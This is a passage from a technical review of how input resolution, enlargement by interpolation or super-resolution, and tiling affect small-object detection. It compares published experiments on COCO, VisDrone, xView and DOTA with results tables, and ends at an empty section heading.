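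The fairest test of whether scale mismatch during training harms detection compares SNIP with ordinary mixed-size training, because both use the same photographs at the same three sizes and differ only in which objects the network learns from. SNIP's AP was 1.9 points higher on small objects, 2.9 points higher on medium ones (40.4 against 37.5) and 2.8 points higher on large ones (50.1 against 47.3). So scale mismatch harms detection of objects of every size and explains only a modest part of the gap between small and large. For small objects, the larger test input mattered more. With training at 800 pixels only, testing at several sizes instead of one raised their AP from 16.3 to 19.5.

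SNIP also reduced outright misses in the stage that proposes regions. For objects under 25 pixels, the share covered by at least one of 900 proposals at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 68.1% to 74.4%. For objects of 50 to 100 pixels, it rose only from 96.7% to 98.0%. But the full method was slow, taking 90 seconds to process 100 images on a graphics card of the time.

Enlarging images still helped detectors with feature pyramids. In a later account of this work, *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection*, Singh, Najibi and colleagues (2021) note that RetinaNet, which has a feature pyramid, drops from 37.8 to 31.9 AP on COCO when the shorter side of the input shrinks from 800 to 400 pixels. They describe 400 pixels as the native resolution. A photograph 480 pixels high loses a little detail at that size, but most of the difference between the two inputs is object size.

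### Training crops that make objects larger

Objects can appear at different sizes in training and testing even when the network's inputs have the same dimensions. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, traced one cause to how programs prepare photographs for an image classifier. For training, the usual program cuts out a random part of each photograph, to add variety, and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. For testing, it resizes the whole photograph and keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels. Resizing only a part of the photograph makes objects appear larger in training than in testing.

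Take a 100-pixel object in a photograph of 500 × 500 pixels. If the training program cuts out a region 250 pixels wide and resizes it to 224, the object becomes 90 pixels wide. The test program resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels, and the object becomes 51 pixels wide. For a square photograph, the general relation is

size in testing ÷ size in training = σ × (side of resized test image ÷ side of training crop)

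where σ is the side of the random region divided by the side of the photograph. With common settings, σ varies between 0.28 and 1 and the second factor is about 1.15. An object in testing can therefore be as small as a third of its training size, and on average it has about 0.80 times that size.

The remedy begins with a larger test image. Dividing 224 by 0.80 gives 280 pixels, and that is close to what worked best. Touvron and colleagues trained one ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, at 224 pixels and tested it at eight sizes without changing it:

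| Test size in pixels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 65.4 |
| 224 | 77.0 |
| 256 | 78.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 |
| 320 | 78.3 |
| 384 | 77.7 |
| 448 | 76.6 |

Detail and object size both vary here, while training is fixed, so either could explain the low scores at 64 and 128 pixels. But lost detail can't explain the decline above 288 pixels, because those images were shrunk less and held at least as much detail as the 288-pixel images.

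Besides unfamiliar object size, the way this classifier averages its features could also explain that decline. Near its end, the classifier averages its internal grid over the whole image. The grid has 7 × 7 cells at an input of 224 pixels, 2 × 2 at 64 and 14 × 14 at 448. Averages over 4 cells vary more than averages over 49, and the share of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64, which the last layers had not been trained to handle.

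The second part of the remedy is therefore to fine-tune the last layers at the new test size. This raised the best accuracy to 79.0%, at 384 pixels. A network trained at only 128 pixels and fine-tuned for testing at 224 reached 77.1%, about the same as one trained at 224 pixels throughout. Most of the training can use lower-resolution images than the test, provided that objects appear at the same size in both and the last layers are fine-tuned at the test resolution.

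The problem with averages is specific to classifiers, because detectors generally predict boxes from individual grid cells and don't average over the whole image. But the shift in object size also affects detectors, since they too train on randomly cropped and rescaled images. The sizes a detector has learned from therefore have to be measured after cropping and rescaling, not in the stored photographs.

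### Testing a trained detector at half and double size

Varga, Koch and Zell (2022), in *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs*, ran the same kind of test on detectors. They used three collections of aerial images: Dota-2 from satellites, VisDrone from drones over cities, and SeaDronesSee from drones looking for people in open water. They trained four families of detectors at four input sizes between 256 and 1,024 pixels on the longer side, then tested each trained detector at half, the same and double its training size. They repeated every training run three times from different random starting points. The detectors, which include Faster R-CNN and YOLOv4, all predate 2021. The paper gives the results for each size only as graphs.

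Halving the test input resolution lowered scores on every dataset, as expected, because it removes detail and shrinks objects at the same time. Doubling the resolution slightly improved most detectors on SeaDronesSee but made them worse on Dota-2.

The Dota-2 images were tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so a detector trained at 512 pixels received more real detail when the test input doubled. Its score fell, although the extra detail should have helped. Since the weights were fixed and no detail was lost, the fall is good evidence of scale mismatch. Varga and colleagues conclude that the detectors were very sensitive to object size and could not take advantage of the higher resolution.

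On VisDrone, doubling the test input size helped detectors trained at the smaller sizes but not those trained at 1,024 pixels. Varga and colleagues explain that few of the validation images had enough native pixels to fill the doubled input, so for those detectors the larger input mostly added interpolated pixels. Raising the training size improved results on all three datasets.

### Drone images where pedestrians gain and buses lose

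Training at the larger size can make enlargement pay off even beyond the native resolution. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *HRDNet*, trained and tested Cascade R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, on VisDrone at two input sizes. They give the native images as 960 to 1,360 pixels on the longer side. An input of 1,333 pixels is therefore already at about the native size or above it, and doubling it to 2,666 pixels adds almost no detail. The experiment varies object size and training together while holding detail nearly fixed. The scores are AP50:

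| Class | Cascade R-CNN, 1,333 pixels | Cascade R-CNN, 2,666 pixels | HRDNet, 2,666 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 37.9 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| Bicycle | 13.3 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Motorcycle | 38.3 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Car | 74.3 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Truck | 34.7 | 32.4 | 42.1 |
| Bus | 52.4 | 44.8 | 59.7 |
| Mean of all ten classes | 36.1 | 40.3 | 46.1 |

The score for pedestrians rose by 13.6 points, so at the smaller input size the detector was missing or misplacing many pedestrians whose pixels held enough information to find them. Singh and Davis gained only 0.3 points by matching the training size, but they tested every version on the same enlarged images, whereas here the test images grew as well. The objects' original size may also matter, since VisDrone's pedestrians are very small and have more to gain from finer grids and easier matching.

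Buses lost 7.6 points and trucks 2.3 at the larger input size, although the mean over all classes rose by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to the wider range of object sizes the network must handle after enlargement. Singh and Davis had seen a similar but smaller drop of 1.2 points for large objects when they added mixed-size training. They suggested that the region of the image that influences each cell was too small to cover a very large object.

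HRDNet, proposed by Liu and colleagues, processes each image at two sizes. A shallow network handles the large copy, because small objects need a fine grid, and a deeper network handles the small copy, which is still adequate for large objects such as buses. HRDNet scored higher on both pedestrians and buses than Cascade R-CNN did at either size, but part of its lead may come from the extra capacity of its additional network.

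Speed limits this approach. Cascade R-CNN processed 9.9 images per second at an input size of 1,333 pixels, 5.4 at 2,666 and 2.9 at 3,800. Going from 2,666 to 3,800 pixels raised mean AP50 by 2.3 points, to 42.6, but cut speed by nearly half.

### Recent sweeps on solar panels and insects

In two sweeps from 2026, the native images are larger than any of the network inputs, so a larger input adds detail as well as size. In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) looked for rooftop solar panels in drone images of Madagascar that are 3,840 to 5,280 pixels wide. They trained five sizes of YOLO11, a detector from 2024, on four fractions of the training data at three input sizes, with three random starting points for each combination. This makes 180 planned runs, but the largest combinations exceeded the graphics card's memory. Detail, object size and training all varied with the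 input size.

The median panel covers 0.6% of the image area. If resizing keeps the proportions of a 16:9 image, the square root of the panel's area is about 24 pixels at an input of 416 pixels, 37 at 640 and 74 at 1,280. These are the mean mAP50 scores over the fractions of training data, with 1 as the highest possible score:

| Input size | Nano | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
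| 416 pixels | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.399 | 0.413 |
| 640 pixels | 0.433 | 0.441 | 0.436 | 0.413 | 0.429 |
| 1,280 pixels | 0.444 | 0.448 | 0.436 | 0.410 | 0.390 |

All five models improved when the resolution rose from 416 to 640 pixels. From 640 to 1,280 pixels, only the two smallest improved, and the largest model's score fell by 0.039. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi write that resolution benefits all models uniformly, which is inconsistent with their own averages.

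The loss in the largest model has several possible causes. It has many parameters and was trained on few images, so it may have learned accidental features of the training set, as the study argues for large models in general. Memory limits also reduced training batches to as few as two images, which can harm a network that adjusts its internal values from batch to batch. Missing runs may also mean that the averages at 640 and 1,280 pixels cover different fractions of the data. The difference of 0.003 in the second-largest model is too small to interpret, since the study describes a difference of 0.005 between two other models as less than the variation between runs.

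The smallest model scored 0.421 with a tenth of the training images and an input of 1,280 pixels, and 0.422 with all of them and an input of 416 pixels. In this dataset, the larger input raised the score about as much as using ten times as many labelled images. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi argue that at 416 pixels, aliasing destroys the texture and edges that identify a panel, and that more images of the same kind can't restore them. This explanation is plausible, but the panels also tripled in size between the two inputs, and the study did not test enlarged copies of the 416-pixel images to separate the effect of size from that of detail.

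Onal and Chen (2026), in *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, compared input sizes for the largest model of RF-DETR that they could train on one graphics card. The task, from a public competition, was to find bees, bumblebees, hoverflies and moths in video frames of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. The organisers kept the labels of the test frames secret and scored the submissions themselves. The overall figures average over ten IoU thresholds, as in COCO, while those for each object size are for an IoU of 0.5:

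| Input size | Training | mAP, all sizes | AP50, small | AP50, medium | AP50, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 pixels | 32 passes through the data | 0.379 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.720 |
| 1,344 pixels | 32 passes through the data | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.500 | 0.720 |
| 1,536 pixels | 12 more passes, starting from the 1,344-pixel model | 0.395 | 0.398 | 0.522 | 0.715 |

Onal and Chen kept the training settings the same for the first two models, so the gain of 0.026 came from the input size, which could have acted through image detail, object size or both. The third model's lower score doesn't show that 1,536 pixels is too large, because its longer training history, restarted learning schedule and smaller steps could each have caused the drop. The dip for medium-sized insects at 1,344 pixels is also hard to attribute to input size, since it nearly vanished at 1,536. Each row is one submission,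 with no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

The same study shows how testing on training images can mislead someone choosing an input size. Onal and Chen had added the validation images to the training data for their final models. Increasing the input size from 1,344 to 1,536 pixels raised the score on those images from about 0.886 to 0.921, apparently because the larger input helped the model memorise them. On the secret test frames, the score fell from 0.405 to 0.395.

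Some of the errors had little to do with resolution. Hoverflies, which resemble bees, had an AP of 0.142 at 1,120 pixels and 0.154 at 1,344. Bumblebees had an AP of 0.435, although the training data held about seven times as many labelled hoverflies. Onal and Chen also trained a small YOLO26 model on 3,506 additional magnified crops of insects, but this did not help it tell the two apart, and the AP for hoverflies stayed near 0.13.

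### Vision-language models that shrink their input

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Many of these models resize every image to a small fixed square, which should make small objects harder to detect, just as a small detector input does. Malikussaid and Gohar (2026), in *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, tried to measure this effect on drone images of wind turbine blades. They compared a YOLO26 detector with three general vision-language models: the open model LLaVA-1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o mini. All three date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

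Each system received the same 70 test images of 640 × 640 pixels. The detector processed them at full size. Malikussaid and Gohar say the general models shrank them to 336 × 336 pixels, which would reduce a defect 20 pixels wide to about 10. On small defects, the detector's recall was 0.852 and GPT-4V's was 0.22. Malikussaid and Gohar attribute GPT-4V's lower recall to the shrinking.

Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because the systems differed in much more than input size. The detector was trained on 325 labelled images of the same kind, with the same four classes. The general models had no such training and were prompted to find all visible defects without being given the list of classes. Two of the four classes were dirt and markings, which a model might reasonably not report as defects. Malikussaid and Gohar then used a list of synonyms to match the models' wording to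 the class names, so an unusual description could also count as a miss. The two classes they describe as rare and small had only 32 examples in the test images.

In the solar panel study, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi also tested YOLO11 before any training on solar panels, with only what it had learned from COCO. Its mAP50 was at most 0.004 for every model and input size. COCO has no class for solar panels, so the detector had no correct label to give, and the low scores don't prove their claim that training on COCO is of no use for the task. After training on panels, the same network scored above 0.4 at the same input sizes.

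Shrinking may still cause some of GPT-4V's misses, and a few more tests would help show how many. Running the trained detector on images shrunk to 336 pixels and enlarged again would measure how much the lost detail harms a system that has already learned the classes. Giving GPT-4V a 336-pixel crop of the original image would preserve the detail around a defect if the model works at 336 pixels, which OpenAI has not confirmed for its two models. Listing the four classes in the question would remove another difference between GPT-4V and the detector. If recall on small defects stayed near 0.22 with the full detail and the class names supplied, input size would not be the main problem.

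## Experiments that enlarge the image: interpolation, super-resolution and tiling

Of the three methods, interpolation best tests how object size affects detection, because it changes little besides size. Super-resolution also adds plausible detail, and tiling runs the detector several times on the same scene, so their results are harder to attribute to size alone.

### Detectors that never learned small objects

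Small objects are tedious to label. In *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) tested whether a detector could find them without training on any. They trained Faster R-CNN, which uses anchor boxes, and FCOS, which predicts boxes from grid points instead, on only the medium and large objects in COCO. Each detector then searched every test photograph for medium and large objects at the normal input size, and searched a copy enlarged by bilinear interpolation for small ones. The researchers scaled the boxes from the enlarged copy back down and merged the two sets.

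Enlarged objects are blurred, whereas the training objects were sharp. Hosoya and colleagues therefore added training photographs that they had shrunk threefold and enlarged again. In a separate experiment they left the test images alone and added shrunken photographs to the training data, so that medium-sized objects could stand in for small ones. The best scores on small objects were:

| Training data | Test image for small objects | AP small, Faster R-CNN | AP small, FCOS |
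|---|---|---|---|
| Objects of all sizes | normal | 11.9 | 22.3 |
| No small objects | normal | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| No small objects, plus shrunken photographs | normal | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| No small objects, plus re-enlarged photographs | enlarged 2.0 times (Faster R-CNN) or 2.2 times (FCOS) | 13.7 | 23.6 |

With enlargement, both detectors slightly outscored the versions trained on all of COCO's small objects. That comparison favors the method, because Hosoya and colleagues never ran the fully trained detectors on enlarged images, which would probably have raised those detectors' scores too. They also chose the enlargement factors using the same images they used for scoring.

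A better comparison tests the same network at two input sizes. The Faster R-CNN that had learned no small objects, and was trained without blurred images, scored 5.2 at the normal size. When the test images were about twice as large, it matched the fully trained detector's 11.9. The weights and the information in the images were the same in both tests, so the whole gain came from the size effect.

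The object sizes suggest why a factor of about two worked best. Faster R-CNN normally resized images to 600 pixels on the shorter side, which enlarges a typical COCO photograph 1.25 times. The smallest objects it was trained on were 32 pixels wide in the original photograph, or 40 pixels in the input. A 20-pixel object is 25 pixels wide in the normal input, smaller than any object it was trained on, but 50 pixels wide in the doubled input.

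Adding shrunken photographs to the training data also gave the detectors examples of objects at the right size, but their scores stayed far below those of the fully trained detectors. Hosoya and colleagues attribute this to differences in context and perspective, since a shrunken nearby car doesn't have the surroundings of a distant one. But enlarged test images have the same problem, as they acknowledge, and those worked. The most likely reason for the difference is that an enlarged object covers more grid cells and is easier to match to a box. Another possible reason is that training treated the unlabelled small objects as background. The detectors would then have learned to reject objects of that size, and enlargement would have moved the test objects out of the rejected range.

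Enlargement had several drawbacks. Adding a pass over a doubled image brings the computation to about five times the usual amount, because the doubled image has four times as many pixels. Hosoya and colleagues put it at twice, counting only the number of passes. Scores on medium and large objects fell steadily as the enlargement factor rose, so the normal pass is still needed. In sample images, FCOS sometimes produced many false detections in the enlarged copy, such as a sports ball on a cupcake and a clock in an eye. It also tended to miss the very smallest objects, such as distant people. Hosoya and colleagues suggest that it made poor use of context. Size may also play a part, at least for Faster R-CNN, because an object under 16 native pixels is still smaller after doubling than anything in the training data.

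The extra pass can be limited to training. Hosoya and colleagues used the two-pass detectors to label small objects in the training photographs, then trained ordinary one-pass detectors on those labels together with shrunken photographs. These detectors scored 11.0 and 22.4 on small objects, close to the scores of the fully trained detectors. FCOS's score depended heavily on the confidence threshold for accepting a label. It was 22.4 with a threshold of 0.7, but 13.6 with 0.3 and 15.2 with 0.9.

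### Satellite images with real, invented and no added detail

If larger objects are what matters, the new pixels don't need to look realistic. Koester and Şahin (2019), in *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection*, tested this by pitting a super-resolution network called MDSR against the crudest form of enlargement. Nearest-neighbour interpolation simply copies pixels, so a fourfold enlargement turns each one into a 4 × 4 block of a single colour. The images came from xView, a satellite collection in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground and a car covers about 13 × 7 pixels. Koester and Şahin trained a separate YOLOv2 detector on each kind of image and measured its AP on vehicles at an IoU of 0.5:

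| Preparation of the images | AP, vehicles |
|---|---|
| Cut into tiles once, not enlarged | 0.4548 |
| Cut into tiles once, nearest-neighbour enlargement, 2 times | 0.4889 |
| Cut into tiles twice, nearest-neighbour enlargement, 4 times | 0.6835 |
| Cut into tiles twice, super-resolution, 4 times | 0.6833 |

Super-resolution produced better-looking images but no better detection. Without repeated training runs, the experiment can't rule out a small difference in either direction, but it does rule out realistic detail as the source of most of the gain.

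The jump from 0.4548 to 0.68 has at least two causes, the enlargement itself and a second round of tiling. For the fourfold versions, the program cut 208-pixel tiles, enlarged them to 832 pixels and cut these into overlapping 416-pixel tiles, the input size of the detector. Koester and Şahin note that the second cut often let the detector find an object in one tile after missing it in another. The twofold version involved only one round of tiling, so its gain of 0.034 better indicates the effect of enlargement alone, at least at that factor.

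Koester and Şahin suspect that enlargement helped by bringing the vehicles closer to the size of objects in ImageNet, on which the network had first trained. The detector's grid may also explain the gain, and neither explanation depends on how the new pixels are produced. YOLOv2 divides a 416-pixel input into 13 × 13 cells of 32 × 32 pixels each. A car of 13 × 7 pixels covers less than a tenth of a cell, so several parked cars can share one. After fourfold enlargement, the car is 52 × 28 pixels and covers about 1.4 cells.

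A year earlier, Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018) reported in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* that enlarging xView images 2× with super-resolution raised mAP by 13 to 36%. Their comparison of image quality includes bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from the 16 nearest old ones, but they never ran a detector on the interpolated images. The gains may therefore come entirely from the size effect, as Koester and Şahin's results suggest.

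Their experiment is still informative because it also varied the real resolution. Shermeyer and Van Etten simulated coarser satellites by blurring the 30 cm images, to imitate a smaller telescope, and then shrinking them by area averaging. They trained separate detectors on each version, with and without super-resolution, to find boats, road vehicles and aircraft. One detector was YOLT, a version of YOLO for satellite images, and the other was SSD, an older design. A detection needed an IoU of only 0.25, because many objects were tiny. The super-resolution scores below are for a neural network called VDSR at a factor of two:

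| Ground covered by one pixel | Average small vehicle, in pixels | YOLT | YOLT with super-resolution | SSD | SSD with super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 16 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 60 cm | 8 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 120 cm | 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 240 cm | 2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 480 cm | 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The standard errors for YOLT are up to 0.03, so even the largest gain in its column, at 30 cm, is only 1.7 standard errors.

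These scores allow a rough version of the three-picture comparison that separates detail loss from the size effect. YOLT scored 0.53 on real 30 cm images, 0.52 on 60 cm images enlarged to the same pixel count, and 0.49 on 60 cm images left small. The detail lost between 30 and 60 cm lowered the score by about 0.01 and the smaller objects lowered it by another 0.03, although both differences are within the margin of error. At 120 cm, by contrast, almost all the drop from 0.53 came from lost detail. Fourfold super-resolution restored the objects to their size at 30 cm, but YOLT scored only 0.39, no better than its 0.41 without enlargement. Super-resolution adds detail of its own, which makes the comparison slightly less clean, but it evidently couldn't replace the detail that was missing.

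YOLT scored 0.59 on the 60 cm images enlarged fourfold, against 0.53 on the real 30 cm images from which Shermeyer and Van Etten had made the 60 cm versions. The 60 cm versions can't contain more information than the 30 cm images. But an average small vehicle was about 31 pixels long after enlargement, compared with 16 in the 30 cm images, and for this detector the extra size seems to have outweighed the lost detail.

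Enlargement therefore helps most when the image still holds enough detail but the objects are too small for the network to use that detail. Enlarging a car that has shrunk to four pixels does little good because too little detail remains.

### When super-resolution beats interpolation

Super-resolution does sometimes beat plain interpolation. Hardy, Dasmahapatra and Kim (2021), in *Can Super Resolution be used to improve Human Pose Estimation*, shrank COCO's validation photographs to a half or a quarter of their width and height, then enlarged them fourfold by several methods. A Faster R-CNN trained on ordinary COCO photographs looked for people. Its AP on people who were small in the shrunken photographs was:

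| Enlargement | From half scale | From quarter scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.322 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 0.399 | 0.351 |
| ESRNET | 0.409 | 0.394 |
| ESRGAN | 0.402 | 0.385 |
| USRNET | 0.411 | 0.392 |
| USRGAN | 0.410 | 0.396 |

At quarter scale, interpolation added 0.029 and the best super-resolution network added another 0.045. The 0.029 may be too low, because many versions of Faster R-CNN resize every image before processing it. If this one did, even the images in the first row were enlarged.

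The most obvious difference from the satellite experiment is the training. Koester and Şahin trained a new detector on each kind of image, so the detector tested on blocky pixels had also been trained on them. Hardy and colleagues used one detector trained on ordinary photographs, which are less blurred than bicubic images. Super-resolution may have helped mainly by making the images more like those training photographs. If so, fine-tuning the detector on interpolated images should close much of the gap, as Singh and Davis found when they fine-tuned a classifier on blurred, enlarged photographs. Hardy and colleagues did not try this.

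The benefit also depended on how large a person was before enlargement. In the half-scale photographs, people who covered fewer than about 3,000 pixels generally became easier to detect, while results for larger people were mixed. Hardy and colleagues also tested pose estimation, in which a second network locates a person's joints. They gave it the correct boxes so missed detections couldn't affect the result. For the smallest people in the quarter-scale photographs, who covered at most 125 pixels, AP rose by up to 160%. The gain was smaller for larger people, and above about 3,500 pixels enlargement did more harm than good. They therefore used the enlarged image only for people below that limit.

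A weaker super-resolution network can do worse than interpolation. Luncanu and Spînu (2026), in *Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution for Small Object Detection*, shrank COCO photographs fourfold and restored them to their original dimensions by bicubic interpolation, either alone or with corrections from SRCNN, an early three-layer network. Objects were the same size in both versions, so only the added detail differed. A YOLOv8 detector scored an mAP50 of 0.3768 on the bicubic images and 0.3587 on the SRCNN images. A variant of SRCNN trained to prioritize edges reproduced edges most accurately but had the lowest mAP50, 0.3421.

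For small objects, Luncanu and Spînu give separate results and use F1, which combines precision and recall at one confidence threshold:

| Image version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.4178 | 0.5619 | 0.4792 |
| Shrunk, bicubic enlargement | 0.4630 | 0.3961 | 0.4269 |
| Shrunk, edge-focused SRCNN at 15% strength | 0.4619 | 0.4028 | 0.4303 |
| Shrunk, detection-aware SRCNN at 15% strength | 0.4675 | 0.4077 | 0.4355 |

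The detection-aware network was trained with an extra objective meant to preserve what the detector needs, and Luncanu and Spînu applied only 15% of its correction to the bicubic image. They apparently chose that strength because it gave the highest F1 on this same test, although the three other strengths they tried also beat bicubic interpolation. They did not include plain SRCNN in the comparison. Even at face value, the gain is tiny, since shrinking cut recall on small objects by 0.166 and the best network recovered 0.012 of that. Object size did not change, so the remaining loss is due to lost detail or to blur that the detector hadn't learned to handle.

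Other researchers have linked the two networks more closely. Koester and Şahin cite work by Haris that used the detector's errors to train the super-resolution network. Detection peaked before measured image quality did. *Remote Sensing Image Super-resolution and Object Detection* (Wang, Bashir and colleagues, 2021) pairs a super-resolution network with a YOLOv5 detector for satellite images. It reports an mAP of 0.758 over five classes, higher than that of standard detectors, but comparing whole systems doesn't show how much the added detail contributed.

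### The risk of invented detail

A super-resolution network might turn a vertical smear a few pixels high into a post when it was really a person, or the reverse. The detector would receive a sharp image either way, with no sign of which edges came from the camera. In a safety-critical system, the detector could then make a high-confidence error where it would otherwise have given an uncertain detection.

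GANs are networks trained to make images look realistic, and they invent the most texture. Shermeyer and Van Etten cite earlier research that found GANs could not recover the exact features of particular objects. Hardy and colleagues tested two GANs, ESRGAN and USRGAN, alongside ESRNET and USRNET, their counterparts trained to minimise pixel errors instead. The GANs were better at detecting small people in only one of four comparisons. They were worse in all four at locating joints in correctly placed boxes. At quarter scale, for example, ESRGAN scored 0.627 and ESRNET scored 0.649.

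Average scores can't show how often a network erases a real object or adds a false one. In Luncanu and Spînu's small-object test, precision rose slightly with the detection-aware network and fell slightly with the edge-focused one, so the share of false detections barely changed. But both networks made only faint corrections, and plain interpolation also produced false detections in Hosoya and colleagues' test. Each enlargement method therefore needs its own count of erased objects and false additions.

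### How tiling works

Tiling offers a way to keep objects large without running a detector on one enormous input. The best-known method is SAHI, short for Slicing Aided Hyper Inference, which Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel (2022), in *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection*, designed to work with any detector. It has five steps:

1. Cut the image into overlapping tiles.
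2. Resize each tile to the detector's input size, keeping its proportions.
3. Run the detector on each tile separately and, optionally, on the whole image as well.
4. Convert the boxes from each tile back to their positions in the full image.
5. Where boxes overlap by more than a set IoU, keep the one with the highest confidence.

A frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels can be covered by eight tiles of 640 × 640 pixels, in four columns and two rows, with an overlap of a quarter, or 160 pixels. With an input size of 640 pixels, the person at 50 metres stays 34 pixels high in one of the tiles, instead of shrinking to 11 pixels when the detector processes the whole frame at once. Tiling in this case prevents both detail loss and the size effect.

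Akyon and colleagues point out that computing time rises in proportion to the number of tiles, while memory use stays fixed. Together, the eight tiles contain 3.3 million pixels, about 14 times as many as the frame shrunk to 640 × 360. A single pass over the full frame would process fewer pixels, 2.1 million, because it has no overlaps.

Akyon and colleagues tested SAHI on VisDrone, the drone images in which Liu and colleagues found that enlargement helped pedestrians and harmed buses. These are AP50 scores for a detector called TOOD:

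| Method | All sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 29.4 | 18.1 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Overlapping tiles | 32.5 | 22.8 | 45.2 | 43.6 |
| Overlapping tiles and whole image | 34.7 | 23.8 | 48.9 | 50.3 |
| Whole image, after fine-tuning on tiles | 36.8 | 24.4 | 53.8 | 66.4 |
| Overlapping tiles and whole image, after fine-tuning on tiles | 43.5 | 31.7 | 59.8 | 65.4 |

Using tiles alone improved detection of small objects but worsened detection of large ones, and adding the whole image reversed that loss. Fine-tuning on tiles raised the overall score more than tiling at test time did, even though the fine-tuned detector processed each image only once.

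Several newer methods try to reduce the computation that tiling requires. *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* (2026) describes *ASAHI*, which fixes the number of tiles instead of their size. With an overlap of 15%, it uses 6 tiles for images up to 1,818 pixels on the longer side and 12 for larger images. This still processes empty background, which *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) tries to avoid by cutting tiles only where a lightweight first detector has found likely objects. However, a small object that the first detector misses may never be examined in a tile.

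### Failures at the edges of tiles

An object on the border between two tiles may appear whole in one and cut off in the other. If tiles overlap by 160 pixels, any object up to 160 pixels wide and high fits inside at least one tile, but a larger one may be cut off in every tile. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) describes how, as a drone descends towards a floating object, the object can grow in the image until fixed tiles start to clip it.

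Cut objects can also produce duplicates. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, give the example of a fragment whose box has an IoU of 0.41 with the box around the whole object. A merging rule with a threshold of 0.5 keeps both boxes, so the system reports a false object alongside the real one. Dividing the shared area by the area of the smaller box catches such fragments, because a fragment lies almost entirely inside the full box. Koester and Şahin used such a rule with a threshold of 75%. More aggressive merging can also fuse neighbouring objects, as Becker and colleagues found with two common methods in crowded scenes.

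Their alternative, SCAHI, combines the passes before choosing any boxes. It collects the raw predictions from every tile and from the whole image in one map with three dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position and object size. Each prediction from a tile has a weight that falls to zero at the tile's inner edges. For a single edge, the weight is

weight = sin²(90° × d ÷ w)

where d is the distance from the edge and w is the width of the overlap. A quarter of the way into the overlap, one tile has a weight of 0.15 and its neighbour 0.85, so the total is always 1. Fragments near an edge therefore count for little. Peaks in the finished map become detections.

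The map must be fine enough to separate neighbouring objects. With the original setting, SCAHI's recall on objects close to another of the same class fell by 20 to 25 percentage points, and a finer map recovered most of the loss. A user who looked only at overall AP could have missed the drop, because scores on isolated objects improved.

### Tiles against one larger input

Most tests of tiling compare it with a whole image at a low input size, so they can't show whether tiles are better than simply using a larger input. Becker and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, made that comparison with eight YOLO models on VisDrone. They fixed their main hypotheses and success criteria in advance and ran the final test images only once per stage of the study, which makes their results more trustworthy than most in this field. These are the AP scores of YOLO26s on those images:

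| Method | AP |
|---|---|
| Whole image at 1,280 pixels | 29.9 |
| SAHI | 28.5 |
| Whole image at 1,280 pixels, plus tiles | 30.6 |
| Whole image at 2,048 pixels | 33.2 |
| Whole image at 2,048 pixels, plus tiles | 32.6 |
| Whole image at 2,048 pixels, plus tiles, merged by SCAHI with the finer map | 34.9 |

Every detector that could be trained at 2,048 pixels scored 1.8 to 3.1 points higher with one pass at that size than with a 1,280-pixel pass with tiles. Enlarging the input was also a better use of computation than enlarging the network. The small YOLOv10 model at 2,048 pixels scored 1.6 points higher than the medium one at 1,280 pixels, with slightly less computation.

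A typical VisDrone image is about 1,360 pixels wide, so most of the step from 1,280 to 2,048 pixels is enlargement. Becker and colleagues trained a separate small YOLOv10 model at each of three sizes, and AP on the validation images rose from 33.7 at 1,280 pixels to 38.5 at 2,048 and 39.5 at 2,560. These gains reflect training at the larger sizes as well as testing at them, as in the older VisDrone experiment by Liu and colleagues. Running the 2,560-pixel model at 3,072 pixels added just 0.1. Current detectors evidently still benefit from enlargement well beyond the native resolution.

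The results on DOTA were different. Its satellite and aerial images are several thousand pixels wide, and the graphics card ran out of memory when Becker and colleagues tried to train on inputs above 2,048 pixels. The small YOLOv10 model had an mAP50 of 65.5 with a single pass at 2,048 pixels, 68.5 with tiles and ordinary merging, and 71.0 with SCAHI. SCAHI took 134 milliseconds per image instead of 28.

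Memory was only part of the explanation. Most DOTA images fit in the card's memory at full resolution when the detector is running rather than training. But a single full-resolution pass scored 4.1 to 5.9 points below tiles with SCAHI, mostly because it missed or misplaced large objects. Combining that pass with the 2,048-pixel one closed the gap. The detector needed a detailed view for small objects and a reduced view for large ones, the same split that Hosoya and colleagues used.

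### Small objects that enlargement does not find

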